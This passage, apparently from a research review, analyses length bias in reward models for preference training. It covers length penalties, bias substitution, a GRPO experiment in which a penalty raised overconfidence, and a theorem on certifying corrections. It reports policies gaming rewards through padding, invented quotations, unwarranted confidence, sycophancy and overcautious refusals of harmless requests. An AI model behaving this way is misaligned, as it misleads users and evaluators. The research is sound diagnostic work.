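Rc-DPO had the highest win rate in every row, with answers 13% to 60% shorter than those of ordinary DPO, so a judge's preference for long answers can't explain its lead. But both Qwen policies won less than half the time, so unless ties were common, they were worse than the models they started from. The length penalty lengthened the answers of both base models, which suggests it wasn't working properly in these runs.

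Results with PPO were similar. Cai and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 policy with reward models of two sizes. With the larger reward models, the policy won 40% of the time with the ordinary reward (average length 597), 45% with ODIN (336) and 49% with Rc-RM (277). Even the Rc-RM policy did not clearly improve on the starting model.

LIFT-plus lowered the win rate in three of the four rows, whereas Yuan and colleagues found that the original LIFT did little harm. In their AlpacaEval results without length limits, LIFT's raw win rates differed from DPO's by −3.1 to +1.3 points. LIFT-plus also uses minimum lengths, and its policies produced the shortest answers in the table, which a judge that favors length would penalize.

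### When the prompt states no length

Most prompts don't state a length, so a policy still needs a default, which LIFT doesn't determine. On prompts without a length limit, LIFT produced longer answers than DPO with both Llama 2 models (220 words against 211, and 242 against 218) and shorter answers with both Llama 3 models (158 against 188, and 285 against 308). The default depends on the original preference pairs and whatever length bias they contain. An adaptive length weight doesn't remove this dependence, because the reward model learns the weight from the same kind of labels.

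The choice of default also affects evaluation. Yuan and colleagues tested one LIFT policy under length limits of varying strictness. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 23% to 29%, although the policy's weights never changed. They therefore argue that evaluators should state a length in the prompt.

A developer can supply the missing length instruction in a system prompt, which is text that the product adds before the user's message. Yuan and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2024 system prompt for Claude 3, which instructed the model to answer very simple questions concisely and complex ones thoroughly, but they knew of no systematic evaluation of how well such prompts worked. This kind of instruction leaves the model to decide which questions are simple. A word limit chosen for each interface, such as a short one for voice, would be easier to check.

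### Omission and padding

An answer that stays within the limit counts as a success in the violation rate, even if it is useless. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a user asked a LIFT policy for help improving their handwriting. Under a 20-word limit, it replied that it would be happy to help and gave no advice. Under a 40-word limit, it gave a few tips on practice, posture and grip, and advice like this could have fitted into 20 words.

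The training data do little to prevent such omissions. In a reversed pair, an answer one word over the limit loses to any answer within it, however poor. The benchmark's judge can penalize missing content because it compares the answer with a baseline, but a single win rate doesn't separate omissions from other faults.

Below the limit, extra words can still raise an answer's score. The baseline is exactly as long as the limit allows, so a tested answer that meets the limit is never longer than the baseline. A judge that favors length will therefore prefer answers that use the full length allowed. Yuan and colleagues say that their benchmark can't be gamed by writing more, but this is true only above the limit.

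The measurements don't settle whether policies pad their answers in this way. Under AlpacaEval's limits, the chat version of Llama 3 wrote 161 words on average with LIFT and 143 with DPO, but LIFT's answers within the limit won no more often than DPO's. On a similar test built from MT-Bench, switching from DPO to LIFT raised the length from 142 to 157 words and the win rate within the limit from about 25% to 29%. The added words may have been useful there, or the judge may have favored the answers simply for being longer.

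Minimum lengths make padding harder to avoid. Cai and colleagues' test for length limits compares two versions of an answer that have the same meaning, so when the limit is a minimum, the correct choice is the longer version. A reward model that passes this test has learned to reward padding when the prompt requires length.

*LIFEBench* (2025) tests exact, maximum and minimum lengths. Many models could follow moderate limits, but most struggled with very short or very long ones, even though only the word count mattered. Models tuned to write long texts often exceeded short limits. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently reached the longest target, 8,192 words, though a word count doesn't show how much of such a text is padding.

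## What happens to other features when length is controlled

Most of these methods lower the reward for length and try to keep the rest of the reward unchanged. The policy's answers can still change in other ways, because confidence, formatting and agreement with the user all vary with length. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "bias substitution" for cases where suppressing one exploited feature shifts optimization to another without improving true quality.

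### Why removing one weight moves another feature

Suppose an answer has two features, length and confidence, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Under the reference policy, the features are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is −0.5. Longer answers are therefore less confident on average, as would happen if hedging took extra words.

The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(R/β). With f for the features, w for their weights and Σ for the covariance matrix, the exponent of the new distribution is

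−½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f + wᵀf/β = −½ (f − Σw/β)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − Σw/β) + constant

This is again a Gaussian with the same covariance, but its mean has moved from zero to Σw/β. For the two features, that means

length shift = (w_length − 0.5 · w_confidence) / β

confidence shift = (w_confidence − 0.5 · w_length) / β

With β = 1, different weights give these shifts, in standard deviations:

| Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Length shift | Confidence shift |
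|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| −1 | 0.4 | −1.2 | +0.9 |
| −1 | 0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

In the first row, the reward favors confidence, but the policy becomes slightly less confident because the length bonus pushes it toward long, hedged answers. Removing the length weight raises confidence by half a standard deviation, although confidence's own weight is still 0.4. A penalty that makes the length weight negative raises confidence further. In the last row, confidence rises even though the reward gives it no weight, because short answers tend to be confident.

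Whether controlling length raises or lowers another feature depends on that feature's covariance with length. If the covariance between confidence and length were +0.5, removing the length weight would lower the confidence shift from 0.9 to 0.4. Controlling length should therefore reduce features that usually come with long answers and increase those that usually come with short ones.

True quality can change at the same time. Suppose a third feature, correct content, has a covariance of 0.3 with length and 0 with confidence. Removing a length weight of 1 then lowers correct content by 0.3, whatever the weight on confidence. Quality and confidence both change because length changes, and neither change causes the other.

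The formula comes from Lamparth and colleagues, who use Gaussian examples to show which outcomes are possible, not to model real training. Real features are not Gaussian, and the covariance between them can change as the policy changes.

### An experiment with a length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues looked for such a shift in training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five models in their best-of-N tests, minus a fixed penalty of λ points per 100 tokens. They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value. At λ = 8, an answer 50 tokens longer than another needs four more points from the reward model to earn the same reward. Each run lasted 600 updates, with four answers per prompt and at most 256 tokens per answer.

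The team then measured answer length on held-out UltraFeedback prompts and ran three other tests. In the first, the policy answered 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and gave the probability that each answer was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers against references. In the second, the policy answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU with a single letter each. The third tested for sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). The team asked the policy a question, pushed back on its reply, and counted how often it changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

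| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
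| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Correct answers lost after pushback | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

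With the strongest length penalty, answers were 34 tokens shorter than without it. The policy was wrong more often but stated higher confidence, although its MMLU accuracy stayed the same. Its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, as measured by AUROC. Rescaling the stated probabilities could reduce the calibration error but couldn't restore accuracy or AUROC. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimization shifted from length to confidence and did harm.

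The size of the harm is uncertain, since the interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. With 1,000 questions, sampling alone would give an interval of about three points either way, so the four runs must have differed a lot.

The sycophancy result is also less definite than "no change" implies. Its intervals extend about six points on each side, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that sycophancy had little room to increase because the starting model already gave in so often. But that model kept 35% of its correct answers after pushback, which left considerable room for an increase.

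### Shorter answers or a shift to confidence?

The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which pushing the policy to write less made it less accurate and the reward model's preference for confidence had no effect. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points at λ = 0 and by 43 points at λ = 8. Of this 19-point increase, 15 points come from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. A policy that became less accurate but kept stating about 80% confidence would look nearly as overconfident.

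The runs with λ = 0 used the same reward model, prompts and algorithm, and confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training. The penalty therefore caused the change, at least over 600 updates. Longer training might change confidence even without a penalty. Lamparth and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from Hosking and colleagues (2024) that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes answers more assertive, although the models in that comparison also differed in base model and training data.

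But these runs can't show how the penalty raised confidence and lowered accuracy. It may have removed an incentive that had offset the reward for confidence, as in the second row of the two-feature table. It may also have made answers shorter, and brevity may have caused both changes, as in the last row. Training with the same penalty but replacing the reward model's score with a constant would help distinguish these explanations, if the answers ended up equally short. If confidence still rose as much, the rise could be explained without the reward model's preference for confidence.

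Two facts count against the crudest version of the simpler explanation. TriviaQA answers are only a few words long, so the penalty can't have lowered accuracy by cutting necessary content from them. And a loss of accuracy alone would not explain why the policy stated higher probabilities. The stable MMLU score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the answers are single letters and the penalty could not have shortened them.

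The penalized policy may also have refused to answer more often, and the grader would presumably count refusals as wrong. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure refusals during the evaluation. They consider an increase unlikely because accuracy was measured against reference answers, not with the reward model, but the policy could still have refused more often.

The penalty also did more than remove a length bias. The reward model had shown only a weak preference for longer answers within prompts, and training without the penalty raised the average length by only 12 tokens, from 192 to 204. The weaker penalty brought the average to 188, close to the starting length, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were small and mostly within the margin of error. Clear effects appeared only at 170 tokens, well below the starting length. The experiment is therefore better evidence about rewarding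 brevity than about correcting a biased score. It is still relevant to practice, because several of the penalties tested in 2026 also cut answers to well below their original length.

Other work supports both conditions for a shift to confidence. Length and confidence probably covary negatively for many prompts, because Zhang and colleagues (2025), whom Lamparth and colleagues cite, found that models can write longer answers when they are unsure, with more hedging and elaboration. Reward models also favor confidence. When Leng and colleagues (2025) appended numerical confidence ratings to otherwise identical answers, the answers with higher ratings got higher scores. No one has yet tested whether the Skywork model came to rely more on confidence during the penalized training. Lamparth and colleagues suggest checking this by regressing its scores on stated confidence within each prompt, with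 length held fixed.

### Biases that remain in length-curated reward models

The developers of several recent reward models curated their preference data to remove the advantage of long answers. Fein and colleagues found that these models still have other biases. In their tests of hedging, they expect a capable reward model to rank answers in this order:

correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

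All five models examined broke the last part of the order by significantly preferring a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer expressed with doubt. The five included Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model in the penalty experiment. The models had the position and agreement biases already described, and their scores also depended on how closely an answer's style resembled that of particular language models.

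This shows that biases persist after length curation, but not that curation moved the bias elsewhere. The older DeBERTa model also penalizes hedging, and it still strongly favors long answers, so length curation can't have created its bias against hedging. Curation may have strengthened that bias in the newer models, but finding out would require training the same model on curated and uncurated data.

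After Fein and colleagues used a probe to correct the hedging bias, each model preferred direct answers on questions where its ranking of the plain answers had been correct, and hedged answers where that ranking had been wrong. The correction therefore preserved some useful information about uncertainty.

A policy could also exploit features other than hedging at a fixed length. Lamparth and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote answers without changing their length and scored them with the same Skywork-Llama-8B model. This audit is unrelated to the reweighting of preference pairs described earlier. Of 17 candidate features, 10 raised the reward even though a strong language model used as a judge disfavored them. These included triple spaces between words, an invented quotation from a named official and made-up supporting details. Wang and colleagues didn't train a policy,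 and they caution that a policy might not learn a bias that its reward model has.

### Agreement with the user

Agreement could become more common under a length penalty if agreeing takes fewer words than disagreeing. Lamparth and colleagues checked whether answers that agreed with the poster were shorter, using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They included only posts where the forum's users had judged the poster to be at fault, and analyzed 14,375 open-ended answers from eight language models. A language model had labeled each answer by whether it endorsed the poster's behavior, and 39% of the answers did.

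They modeled an answer's length as

length = β₀ + β₁ · endorses + model effect + post effect + error

The model effect accounts for some language models writing more than others, and the post effect accounts for some posts drawing longer answers. With both effects included, endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter, with a 95% interval of 109 to 140. Without the post effect, the difference was 73 characters. Endorsing answers were shorter on average for six of the eight models.

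A second measure, the verdict each model gave on the post in reply to a separate question, showed no reliable difference in length. Answers from models whose verdict cleared the poster were 15 characters shorter, with an interval from 30 shorter to 0.3 longer. This is limited evidence against the association, because the verdict describes a different reply from the one whose length the researchers measured. The verdict agreed with the first measure on only 72% of the answers.

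A penalty on length would favor endorsement in this setting even if endorsement had no effect on the reward model's score, as in the last row of the two-feature table. But the data are observational, and nobody trained a policy on these posts. The penalty experiment did train policies and found no clear increase in sycophancy, but it measured whether the policy abandoned a correct factual answer under pressure. That may have little to do with the length of advice about personal conduct.

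Other evidence suggests the opposite. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that answers exploiting length and answers exploiting sycophancy occupied nearly the same region of a reward model's internal features. A detector trained on one kind of exploit also recognized the other, and a policy optimized to exploit only one became worse on both. Their length exploit was verbosity, so in that setting sycophancy came with longer answers. Length and sycophancy would then covary positively, and reducing the reward for length should also reduce sycophancy. Whether length control makes a policy more or less sycophantic may therefore depend on the kind of prompt.

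### Refusals after a length penalty

Miao and colleagues (2025) took the fixed length penalty from the 2023 work on PPO and tested it with a different reward model and newer policies, built on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the penalized policy's win rate with GPT-4 as the judge still declined late in training. Miao and colleagues found that the policy was still exploiting the reward model through overcautious refusals.

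A length penalty could plausibly encourage refusals, since they take few words. But Miao and colleagues only gave examples of refusals and did not compare how often the policy refused with and without the penalty. It may have refused just as often without the penalty, which would mean the penalty left a second exploit in place. Lamparth and colleagues read the result as the same pattern they found for confidence, but the comparison does not support that conclusion.

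*Patterning in Practice* provides clearer evidence of a move toward refusals. Its reward model came to favor short refusals of harmless requests after the training pairs were reweighted. No policy was trained with this reward model, so the effect on actual answers is unknown.

In another case, refusals hardly changed. Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on rewritten answers to make it ignore features unrelated to quality, including length. Lamparth and colleagues report that, at every N, best-of-N selection with this model refused harmless prompts only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than selection with the original reward model. DPO with the new model shortened answers by about 4% and raised the length-controlled win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%. Refusals may have changed so little partly because the method shortened answers much less than a strong length penalty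 does.

### Paragraphs, lists and other formatting

Longer responses usually have more formatting, so based on the two-feature example, controlling length should reduce formatting. Data from Shinoda and colleagues can be used to check this. They scored RewardBench pairs with two reward models, FsfairX and GRM, then adjusted the scores using either a penalty of 0.001 points per character or the fitted length curve. For each of several features, they reported accuracy separately for pairs in which the correct answer had more of the feature and pairs in which it had less.

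Subtracting the second accuracy from the first gives a rough measure of how much a reward model favors the feature. This difference also depends on how hard the pairs are, but every column uses the same pairs, so a change between columns shows whether the correction made the model favor the feature more or less.

| Gap in accuracy (points) | FsfairX: original | FsfairX: penalty | FsfairX: curve | GRM: original | GRM: penalty | GRM: curve |
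|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 17.2 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 0.6 | −2.9 | 2.3 |
| Paragraphs | 17.6 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.1 | −3.1 | 6.2 |
| Exclamation marks | 19.7 | 14.2 | 13.1 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| Words shared with the prompt | −3.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 0.4 |

The preference for paragraphs moved in the same direction as the preference for length in all four cases. It fell sharply for FsfairX under both corrections. For GRM, it fell with the penalty and rose with the curve, which had moved that model slightly toward longer answers. The preference for exclamation marks followed the same pattern except for GRM with the curve, where it changed by less than a point. These results don't suggest that either correction moved the reward from length to visible formatting.

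The last row moved in the opposite direction every time. Words from the prompt tend to make up a larger share of short answers, because the total number of words is smaller. Every correction that moved a model toward shorter answers also moved it toward answers that reuse the prompt's words. The changes are only one to four points, and the GRM figures could easily be due to chance, but the directions match the prediction. For bold text, accuracy on pairs where the correct answer had less of it was always exactly two thirds or 100%, so there were probably too few pairs to draw a conclusion.

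A length correction of this kind can't change how the reward compares two answers of equal length. If FsfairX gives a bonus for paragraphs beyond what their length explains, the corrected score still contains that bonus. A policy could then write the same number of words in more paragraphs, and the table couldn't show this because it ranks existing answers.

Methods that retrain the reward model carry a different risk, because training can replace length with a feature that predicts it. In the regression on Chatbot Arena votes, the coefficient for lists more than tripled when the regression left out length. A reward model that can't use length might likewise rely more on lists. Lamparth and colleagues point to a similar result from image classification, where Li and colleagues (2023) found that discouraging a network from using one known shortcut made it rely more on another. There is little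 evidence from language models on whether this happens with lists. Cai and colleagues examined format bias in a reward model trained with length instructions, but they did not test whether the bias carried over to the answers of a trained policy.

### Repetition and completeness

A length penalty should suppress repetition more reliably than any other feature, because repeated text adds tokens but no information. Direct measurements are rare. Of the 30 papers that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, none tracked any feature of a trained policy's answers except the intended target, length and refusals. Most of the evidence on repetition therefore comes from judges with no length correction, such as GPT-4, which tended to reject answers pasted three times.

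Completeness is more likely to suffer. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with GRPO on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria for what an answer should include. Among answers to the same prompt, meeting these criteria correlated with length, but meeting criteria about what to avoid did not. After training, judges who didn't see the rubrics rated the policy about one point higher on a seven-point scale for completeness, but lower for factual correctness, relevance, conciseness and overall quality. The experiment had only one run and no length control, but it suggests that a length penalty would reduce completeness first, and that losing some completeness need not make answers worse overall.

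Wu and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing this by using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. When they gave relevance more weight, answers became shorter, and the factuality and completeness rewards fell. They interpreted this as a conflict between goals. Lamparth and colleagues note that the scores came from the same reward models that trained the policy, so the result can't show whether true quality declined.

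General quality ratings often change little when answers get shorter. Shinoda and colleagues also used the length penalty to label preference pairs and trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on those pairs with DPO.

| Policy and reward model | Characters: original | Characters: penalty | Raw win rate: original | Raw win rate: penalty | MT-Bench: original | MT-Bench: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
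| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 2,368 | 1,881 | 49.7% | 46.9% | 7.64 | 7.60 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 2,193 | 1,571 | 47.5% | 40.2% | 7.45 | 7.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 1,931 | 1,611 | 58.6% | 54.6% | 8.07 | 8.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 1,779 | 1,400 | 57.2% | 50.0% | 8.01 | 7.84 |

Answers became 17% to 28% shorter, while MT-Bench ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, moved by less than 0.2 points. Raw win rates fell in every row, and fell most where answers had shortened most. This could reflect missing content or the judge's preference for length. ODIN's scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning had also stayed close to those of ordinary policies. These results are evidence against a large loss of general ability, but they don't rule out a narrower change like the one in the penalty experiment, where MMLU accuracy held steady while accuracy on open factual questions fell by 15 points.

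## What evidence would show that the exploit is gone

Developers usually check a length correction on a fixed set of answers, often the same set they used to estimate it. Lamparth and colleagues call this set the audit distribution. A policy trained on the corrected reward writes new answers, which can differ from the audit answers in length, tone and content, and whether the policy still exploits the reward depends on these new answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can certify in general that the correction worked, and that measurements of the trained policies' answers can.

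### Corrections and their outcomes

Their account starts with a list of measurable features of an answer, such as its length and its stated confidence. The reward's reliance on these features is the set of coefficients in the linear fit that best predicts the reward from all of them together. With Φ for the column of features and averages taken over the audit answers, the coefficients are

g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[ΦR]

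A correction for length is any change to the reward that brings the length coefficient closer to zero. The standard version subtracts length's fitted share:

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − g_length · len(y)

This correction makes the reliance on length exactly zero on the audit answers and leaves the reliance on every other feature unchanged. Rechecking the length coefficient on the same answers therefore cannot show that the exploit is gone, because the correction guarantees a coefficient of zero there.

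Lamparth and colleagues define the outcome by comparing two policies trained from the same reference policy with the same β, one on R and the other on R′. They look at the changes in average true quality and in the average of every other spurious feature. A feature is spurious if true quality doesn't depend on it among answers to the same prompt that match on all the other listed features.

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | At least one other spurious feature changes |
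|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side shift |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

Shifts toward features that quality does depend on don't count as substitution. The label "no effect" is slightly misleading because it includes corrections that only make answers shorter. If length is spurious, being shorter doesn't make an answer better. A developer who wants concise answers would call such a correction a success, but would then have to define true quality to include concision.

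### Identical audit results, different outcomes

The impossibility theorem shows that no score that depends only on the audit answers can distinguish among success, success with a side shift, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the original and corrected rewards, all the listed features and the true quality of each answer. The proof keeps the audit answers, the reward and the correction the same, and changes only the reference policy.

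The earlier two-feature example, with correct content as a third feature, shows how this works. Let the reward be

R = length + 0.4 · confidence + content

with every feature in standard deviations, and let true quality be content alone. In the audit answers, the three features are uncorrelated. Subtracting the length term lowers the correlation between reward and length from 0.68 to zero. On pairs of audit answers with perfect quality labels, the reward's accuracy rises from 74% to 88%.

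Suppose we train policies with β = 1 from five reference policies that differ only in how length covaries with confidence and content. Removing a length weight of 1 from the reward lowers each feature's average by its covariance with length.

| Reference policy | Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with content | Change in confidence | Change in true quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
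| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side shift |
| C | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

Policy A's long answers tend to contain less correct content, perhaps because they ramble, so discouraging length improves quality. The same correction harms policy D, whose long answers tend to contain more correct content. The audit results are identical in all five cases, so no score calculated from them can indicate which outcome will occur.

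The choice of audit answers can also determine whether a correction raises or lowers quality. Lamparth and colleagues construct a reward that contains both length and the square of length, so its slope is negative among very short answers and positive among average ones. The estimated slope is −1.4 on answers averaging 1.5 standard deviations below the usual length, so the correction adds a bonus for length to cancel it. The estimated slope is 1.0 on answers of average length, so the correction adds a penalty instead. With the same reference policy, in which longer answers have somewhat more content, the bonus raises true quality by 0.14 and the penalty lowers it by 0.10.

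In simulations with 100,000 preference pairs, the predicted outcome occurred in all 50 repetitions of each setting. The simulated answers followed the same Gaussian model as the theory, so this confirms the algebra but doesn't show that real policies behave this way.

Scores based on rankings also miss changes in the reward's scale. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged but affects the trained policy as much as halving β. Corrections often change this scale. Suppose the reward is 0.5 · length + confidence + content, and length has covariances of −0.6 with confidence and −0.4 with content. Subtracting the length term raises the reward's standard deviation from 1.12 to 1.41, because length had partly canceled the other two terms. If the reference policy has the same covariances, the trained policy's KL divergence from it rises by 60%, although β hasn't changed. Some of the changes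 in the policy would then come from stronger optimization rather than from removing length.

### Measuring the trained policies

Under the companion theorem, measuring both policies' answers is enough to identify the outcome, provided the true quality of those answers and a list of the spurious features are known. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by exactly these measurements. The theorem is useful in practice because it specifies what a paper has to report.

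The same reasoning applies to DPO, since only the two policies' answers matter, not how they were trained. A developer can therefore use this test on Park's length penalty, SimPO or SamPO. Lamparth and colleagues prove the impossibility result for DPO only when the correction acts on a finished policy's implicit reward, but they expect it to hold for changes to the loss as well.

A developer can sometimes estimate the trained policy's averages without full training, by taking audit answers from the reference policy and giving each a weight proportional to exp(R/β), scaled separately for each prompt. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the estimate uses information about the reference policy that an ordinary benchmark score doesn't include. But the estimate is unreliable when the trained policy often produces answers that the reference policy rarely produces. With β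 = 0.1, an answer that scores half a point higher than another gets about 148 times its weight, so a few answers can dominate the estimate.

Best-of-N has a related limitation, because always taking the highest-scoring answer ignores β. As N grows, sampling one of the N answers with probability proportional to exp(R/β) comes closer to the policy that training aims for.

### What the usual evidence covers

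A near-zero correlation between reward and length on a benchmark does not show that the correlation is also near zero on a policy's own answers. DPO's implicit reward, for example, hardly correlated with length on the training data but did on the trained policies' own answers. Lamparth and colleagues report that even with Park's length penalty, length explained 19% to 37% of the variation in reward on such answers in 11 of 12 settings, although part of this is an artifact of summing over tokens.

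Accuracy on a reward benchmark is more informative, though the theorem also applies to it. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimized a policy against each. They judged each policy by using the other reward models in turn as the standard of true quality. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the policy's result was 0.75 with best-of-N and 0.61 with PPO. Collecting more responses per prompt for the benchmark raised the correlation by only about 0.05. Accuracy is a useful predictor, but reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

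Two other comparisons give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Ivison and colleagues (2024) trained policies with four reward models. The one with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the worst policy, and one that scored 73.6 produced the best. But the policies' average scores differed by at most 1.2 points, and each came from a single run. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a reward model to respond more consistently to changes in the instruction. Its accuracy changed by at most one point, yet human raters found the resulting policy useful 58% of the time, compared with 51% before.

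Newer benchmarks address some of these problems. RM-Bench varies length and formatting, and it compared its scores with the results of trained policies, but only once and for four reward models. RewardBench 2 includes a test with ties, in which the size of score differences matters as well as the order of the scores. It also found that a high score may not carry over to PPO when the reward model and the policy are built on different base models. This fits the theorem, in which the reference policy determines the outcome.

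An LC win rate uses the trained policy's answers, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It estimates the change in quality, subject to its own errors, but leaves out the other features. In the example, a perfect LC win rate would show that quality improved with reference policies A and B and declined with C and D. It would not show that answers became more confident with B but not with A.

### A survey of 30 methods

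Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough to certify success. Twelve showed that quality improved in the trained or selected answers but didn't measure a stated list of other spurious features. Thirteen didn't measure the change in quality at that stage.

In the remaining five papers, by Singhal, Park, Bu, Huang and Fein and their colleagues, quality fell in at least one setting. The evidence for Huang and Fein comes from the best-of-N comparison that Lamparth and colleagues ran. The methods in this group didn't necessarily fail overall. Fein's probe, for example, usually helped on AlpacaEval. When a paper reported no uncertainty, the survey used only the sign of the change, so even a small drop could count.

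Fixing several biases is not enough to certify that the exploit is gone. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* tests its method on length, sycophancy and formatting, and reports better benchmark results after reinforcement learning. To show that its length correction did not push the policy toward other biases, one would also need to measure how sycophancy and formatting changed in the policy trained with that correction.

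### A test protocol

Lamparth and colleagues turn their results into recommendations for papers that claim to remove a bias. For a length correction, the steps are roughly as follows:

1. List the features regarded as spurious. The list should include at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and preferably formatting and hedging.
2. Choose two or more reference policies that descend from different base models.
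3. Optimize each one against the original and the corrected reward under the same conditions, using best-of-N or a short run of PPO or GRPO.
4. Compare the quality of the answers with a judge that doesn't share the reward's criteria. A judge with the same criteria would tend to approve of whatever the policy had exploited.
5. Measure every listed feature in both sets of answers and report the changes, including those in features the correction didn't target.
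6. Report the standard deviation of the reward before and after the correction. Rescaling the corrected reward to the original standard deviation helps separate the effect of removing length from the effect of stronger or weaker optimization.
7. Estimate the correction again on audit data from a different source, for example human instead of automatic labels, and see whether the outcome changes.
8. If quality doesn't improve, repeat the test with only part of the correction, such as a quarter, half and three quarters.

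They also recommend estimating the correction within prompts to avoid the pooling error.

The protocol requires a lot of compute. Comparing the original and corrected rewards with two reference policies and four random seeds takes 16 training runs, and including three partial corrections adds another 24. Best-of-N requires less compute.

The partial corrections are meant to show why quality fell. If one of them gives better answers than the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, Lamparth and colleagues conclude that length carried useful information. They acknowledge an exception in their own Gaussian model. In the example with reference policy D, true quality depends only on content, but longer answers happen to have more content. Applying any fraction c of the correction therefore lowers quality by 0.5c.

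### Objections to the account

The impossibility theorem proves that misleading cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. In an earlier abstract, Lamparth and colleagues wrote that the different outcomes "produce identical observables" on audit data. They later changed this to "can produce", which is all the theorem supports. The correlations of 0.61 and 0.75 between benchmark accuracy and policy results suggest that audit scores are often informative in practice. The theorem also matters less to a developer who knows the reference policy and can sample from it than to someone publishing a single score for all users.

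A more basic difficulty is deciding which features are spurious, because that depends on which other features are listed. If the list includes the number of correct facts, length may be spurious, since repeating the same facts in more words adds nothing. If the list omits facts, length counts as relevant to quality, because longer answers will often be better on average. A correction for some other bias could then make answers longer without the change counting as substitution.

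How to classify the length-penalty experiment depends on the same decision. Lamparth and colleagues treat stated confidence as spurious with respect to factual accuracy. But before training, a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 71% of the time. That figure comes from comparing answers to different questions, while the definition of spurious applies to answers to the same question. If confidence also tracks correctness among answers to the same question, it isn't spurious, and the result would be overcorrection instead of substitution, though the loss of accuracy is the same either way.

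"True quality" can also be defined in different ways. The experiment measured it by accuracy on factual questions, but a user might care more about clear explanations or useful advice. A correction that lowers factual accuracy but improves clarity could count as harmful or successful, depending on how much weight each gets.

An outcome can count as substitution even if the other feature doesn't move in a harmful direction. The published proof uses a covariance of +0.5 between length and the second spurious feature, while the table above uses −0.5. The theorem holds with either sign. With a positive covariance, removing the reward for length lowers the second feature too. The policy then exploits both features less, but the outcome still counts as substitution if quality falls. A report should therefore give the direction of each change as well as the label.

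Measured changes are also almost never exactly zero. Lamparth and colleagues suggest treating a change as zero if it is within sampling error, which for 95% confidence means 1.96 standard errors. This rule makes it easier to conclude from a small study that nothing shifted, because its standard errors are large. A stricter rule would set the largest acceptable change in advance and require the whole confidence interval to lie within that limit. Testing many features, on the other hand, makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent features and no real changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Lamparth and colleagues accept this risk because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a substitution.

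Averages can hide important changes. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and it states 90% confidence in those and 50% in the wrong ones. If a correction makes it state 70% for every answer, the average is still 70%, but the stated confidence no longer helps a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Measures such as AUROC, or separate averages for correct and incorrect answers, would detect this.

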